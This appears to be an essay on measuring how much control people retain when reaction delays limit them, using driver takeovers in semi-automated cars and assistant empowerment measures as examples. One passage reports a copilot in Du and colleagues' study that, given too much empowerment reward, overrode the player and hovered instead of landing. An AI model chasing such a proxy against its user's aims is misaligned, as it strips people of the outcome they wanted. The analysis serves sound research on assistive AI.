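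In a simple example, a lamp has two buttons, ON and OFF. Just before a person presses one, a coin toss decides whether the buttons swap functions, and a sign shows the result. A quick person reads the sign and can turn the lamp on or off as they choose, which gives them 1 bit of control. A slow person has to press before taking in the sign, so they have no control over the lamp, which comes on half the time whichever button they press.

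Open-loop empowerment, measured by the final state of the lamp, gives both people 0 bits because it fixes their choice before the coin toss. The closed-loop version gives both of them 1 bit. Adding the slow person's delay would not correct this, because the closed-loop version measures information about the whole course of events. Anyone who sees both the sign and the lamp can work out which button the slow person pressed, so the press still conveys 1 bit even though the person could not steer the result. Once the goal-based measure includes the delay, it gives the quick person 1 bit and the slow person log₂(¼ + ¼), or −1 bit, where a negative number means very little control.

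A better count would let each action depend only on observations that are at least one reaction time old, and would include only the results the person can bring about on purpose. This is an ordinary decision problem whose state includes the last thing the person took in and every action they have begun since. The number of possible action histories grows quickly with the delay. With three possible actions every tenth of a second and a delay of one second, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, recent histories for each observation. People predict roughly where things are now instead of going through such a list.

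Du and colleagues' game gives some idea of how much delay can hurt performance. Without a copilot, the program they used as a skilled player landed 58.2% of the time. When it repeated old inputs on some steps (the "Laggy" version), it landed 11.9% of the time, even though it was just as skilled on the steps when it made a fresh choice. They did not match the lag to measured human reaction times, so the size of the drop applies only to this game and this lag.

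A driver has to decide which plans to rule out. A smooth lane change takes about 2.6 seconds, and Green gives 1.5 seconds as the typical time to brake for a surprise. A typical driver therefore can't abandon the lane change in response to anything that happens in its last 1.5 seconds, which is more than half of it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that another car moves into the gap during that period, and that braking hard in the original lane succeeds 95% of the time. A planner that ignores the delay is built as if the driver would swerve back if necessary, so it gives the lane change a 100% chance of success and selects it. With the delay included, the lane change succeeds only 90% of the time, so braking is the better plan.

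### Ways to give the person more time

An assistant that finds an option about to expire can warn the person earlier, slow events down, make sure that doing nothing is safe, or act by itself. The same illustrative driver, who needs to begin a four-second manoeuvre within 3 seconds, shows what the first two are worth:

| What the car does | Driver must begin within | Chance of beginning in time | Capacity |
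|---|---|---|---|
| Warns 7 s ahead | 3 s | 24% | 0.14 bits |
| Warns 9 s ahead | 5 s | 71% | 0.52 bits |
| Warns 7 s ahead and brakes gently | 6 s | 84% | 0.67 bits |
| Warns 11 s ahead | 7 s | 92% | 0.79 bits |

The first two extra seconds of warning add 0.38 bits and the next two add 0.27. Earlier warnings are the simplest remedy because the person keeps all the control, but they require the car to detect the problem earlier. The estimated gains also assume that drivers respond just as quickly when they have more time, which experiments contradict.

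The assistant must also avoid using up the available time. Heitzig and Potham's assistants sometimes ask for confirmation before they obey, in case the person gave the command by mistake. In an example from their 2026 paper, where people err 10% of the time and there is no deadline, one confirmation is best. If a confirmation took one second, the illustrative driver would have to begin within 2 seconds instead of 3, and the chance of doing so would fall from 24% to 5%. An assistant that accounts for expiry would ask for confirmation before deleting a file, but not before swerving.

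Slowing events down gives a person more time to take over, even when the problem appears late. Suppose the car in the blocked-lane example starts braking at 2 m/s² as it issues the request. After *t* seconds it has covered 33.3*t* − *t*² metres, so it reaches the obstacle 233 metres away after 10 seconds instead of 7, travelling at 48 km/h. The driver can use all three extra seconds to take over, because the time needed to move one lane across doesn't depend on speed. The copilot in Lunar Lander did much the same when it slowed the spacecraft.

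Gaining time has drawbacks, however. When Du and colleagues gave too much weight to the empowerment reward, the copilot overrode the player and hovered without landing. A car with the same fault might crawl along whenever it was unsure, because a slow car keeps more options open. This may also reduce other people's options. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) finds that an assistant that increases one user's empowerment can reduce a bystander's. Drivers behind a car that brakes for no visible reason are bystanders of this kind.

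If the car brakes slightly harder, at 2.4 m/s², it stops just before the obstacle and the driver no longer has a deadline. This is a safe default, the approach in the UN rules for Level 3 cars. Empowerment over the next few seconds is a poor measure of its value. In the Z-channel, the driver has 0.14 bits of empowerment whether doing nothing leads to a gentle stop or a collision, because the measure counts distinguishable results regardless of whether anyone would want them.

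Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct an extreme example of this problem. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One assistant blocks all four goals but gives the person seven unrelated switches. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which allows 8³ sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment. A second assistant makes every goal reachable but freezes the switches, and the person's empowerment is only 3.7 bits. Similarly, a car could raise its driver's empowerment by unlocking the radio while the lane ahead stays blocked.

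Looking further ahead partly corrects for this. A driver whose car has stopped can still take the wheel a minute later and drive around the obstacle, so a safe stop postpones the option instead of removing it. It also helps if the driver knows in advance what the car will do. Heitzig and Potham argue that an assistant should make binding commitments because people can plan better around behaviour they can rely on. A driver who knows that the car will stop by itself has less reason to grab the wheel before looking.

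The assistant may have to act by itself when the person has almost no chance of acting in time and no safe default exists. For example, by the time the operator in the Tempe crash looked up, she could no longer have prevented it, so an assistant that swerved then would not have taken a usable option away from her.

Sharing control before that point is less straightforward. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024) examines an assistant that estimates which of several goals the user is pursuing and helps towards the likeliest. It accumulates evidence from the user's inputs, so it lags when the user changes their mind. If every second of input counted equally, someone who had steered towards one goal for five seconds would have to steer towards another for about five more before the assistant switched goals. The paper also finds that the assistance limits what the user can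 do, whatever their input. A person who needs to reverse a decision quickly could therefore have less control with such help than without it.

People may also act later when they expect help. *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* (2021) found in a driving simulator experiment that drivers generally braked later when the automation shared control during the takeover than when they took over alone. Most still had larger safety margins in urgent situations, so the help was worthwhile. But an assistant that measured these drivers' braking times would conclude that they needed help, when its own help was probably part of the reason they were slow.

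### Reasons not to discount slow options

Drivers sometimes choose to take over slowly. Liang and colleagues classify the experiment with the older readers as low urgency, meaning that the drivers faced no foreseeable collision or had at least 15 seconds. The older readers may therefore have finished their sentence before taking over. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, takeover times are 1.59 times as long at low urgency as at high urgency. Dividing the older readers' times by this factor gives a mean of 2.72 seconds, and 67% of these readers would then begin within 3 seconds. The option would be worth 0.47 bits instead of 0.14.

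This is a serious objection to the illustrative figure, which may be too low by a factor of more than three. It is a weaker objection to discounting itself, because 0.47 bits is still less than half the nominal count. Drivers in the Iowa traffic-jam experiment had a real deadline, and those looking down at a phone still failed about half the time. The best fix is to measure people under the deadline the assistant is concerned with. Where no such data exist, the assistant could use a range, here 0.14 to 0.47 bits, and check whether its decision is the same at both ends.

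Practice also makes people about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. If one practice run helped the older readers by that much and their times kept the same relative spread, 48% of them would begin within 3 seconds, and the option would be worth 0.31 bits, double its value without practice. An assistant that treats people's current speed as fixed would miss this easy way to give them more control, and would probably make them slower by taking over whenever they might fail. It could instead hand back control on a clear road from time to time, with plenty of warning, and update its estimate. It is less certain how long the benefit lasts, because most experiments measure the second takeover within minutes of the first.

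Applying a discount can also make it accurate. Suppose a car estimates that its driver will probably react too late, so it starts swerving by itself. The driver gets no practice, comes to rely on the car and becomes slower, and the records contain no successful takeovers that might correct the estimate. Heitzig and Potham (2026) acknowledge the general problem that a model used for decisions sometimes has to predict things that its predictions influence, and they suggest counterfactual queries as a possible solution. Here, the assistant would have to estimate how fast the driver would react if it had left the option open, which it can learn only by sometimes doing so.

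The discount can even weaken rules meant to protect people. Heitzig and Potham designed their 2025 measure to stop an assistant from taking away anyone's last choice for the benefit of others. A person with W bits of power adds 2^(−W) to a penalty that the assistant tries to keep low. Reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 raises the penalty by 0.5. Another person with 1 bit adds only 0.5 in total, so no increase in that person's power can make up for the loss.

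This protection depends on counting the last choice as a full bit. For the driver with a 24.3% chance of acting in time, that choice is worth 0.08 bits, and removing it raises the penalty by only 0.056. The assistant could offset that by raising someone else from 1 bit to about 1.17. People with slow reactions would lose their protection first. Younger readers in the same experiment averaged 3.61 seconds, which gives them a 44% chance of beginning within 3 seconds. Their choice is therefore worth 0.27 bits, nearly twice as much as the older group's.

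The best reply is to use different counts for different decisions. When an assistant decides whether it can rely on a person to act, it should discount the option heavily and plan for the slowest plausible response, because an optimistic estimate could lead to a crash. To decide whether it may remove the option, it should instead count it in full, or at least at the person's fastest plausible speed, because a pessimistic estimate would take away control the person has. For the older reader, this means the car should prepare to stop by itself but leave the steering wheel connected. The two counts conflict only when the person's input would interfere with the car's emergency manoeuvre. Someone has to decide in advance which has priority in that case, and that decision can't be derived from any measure of empowerment.
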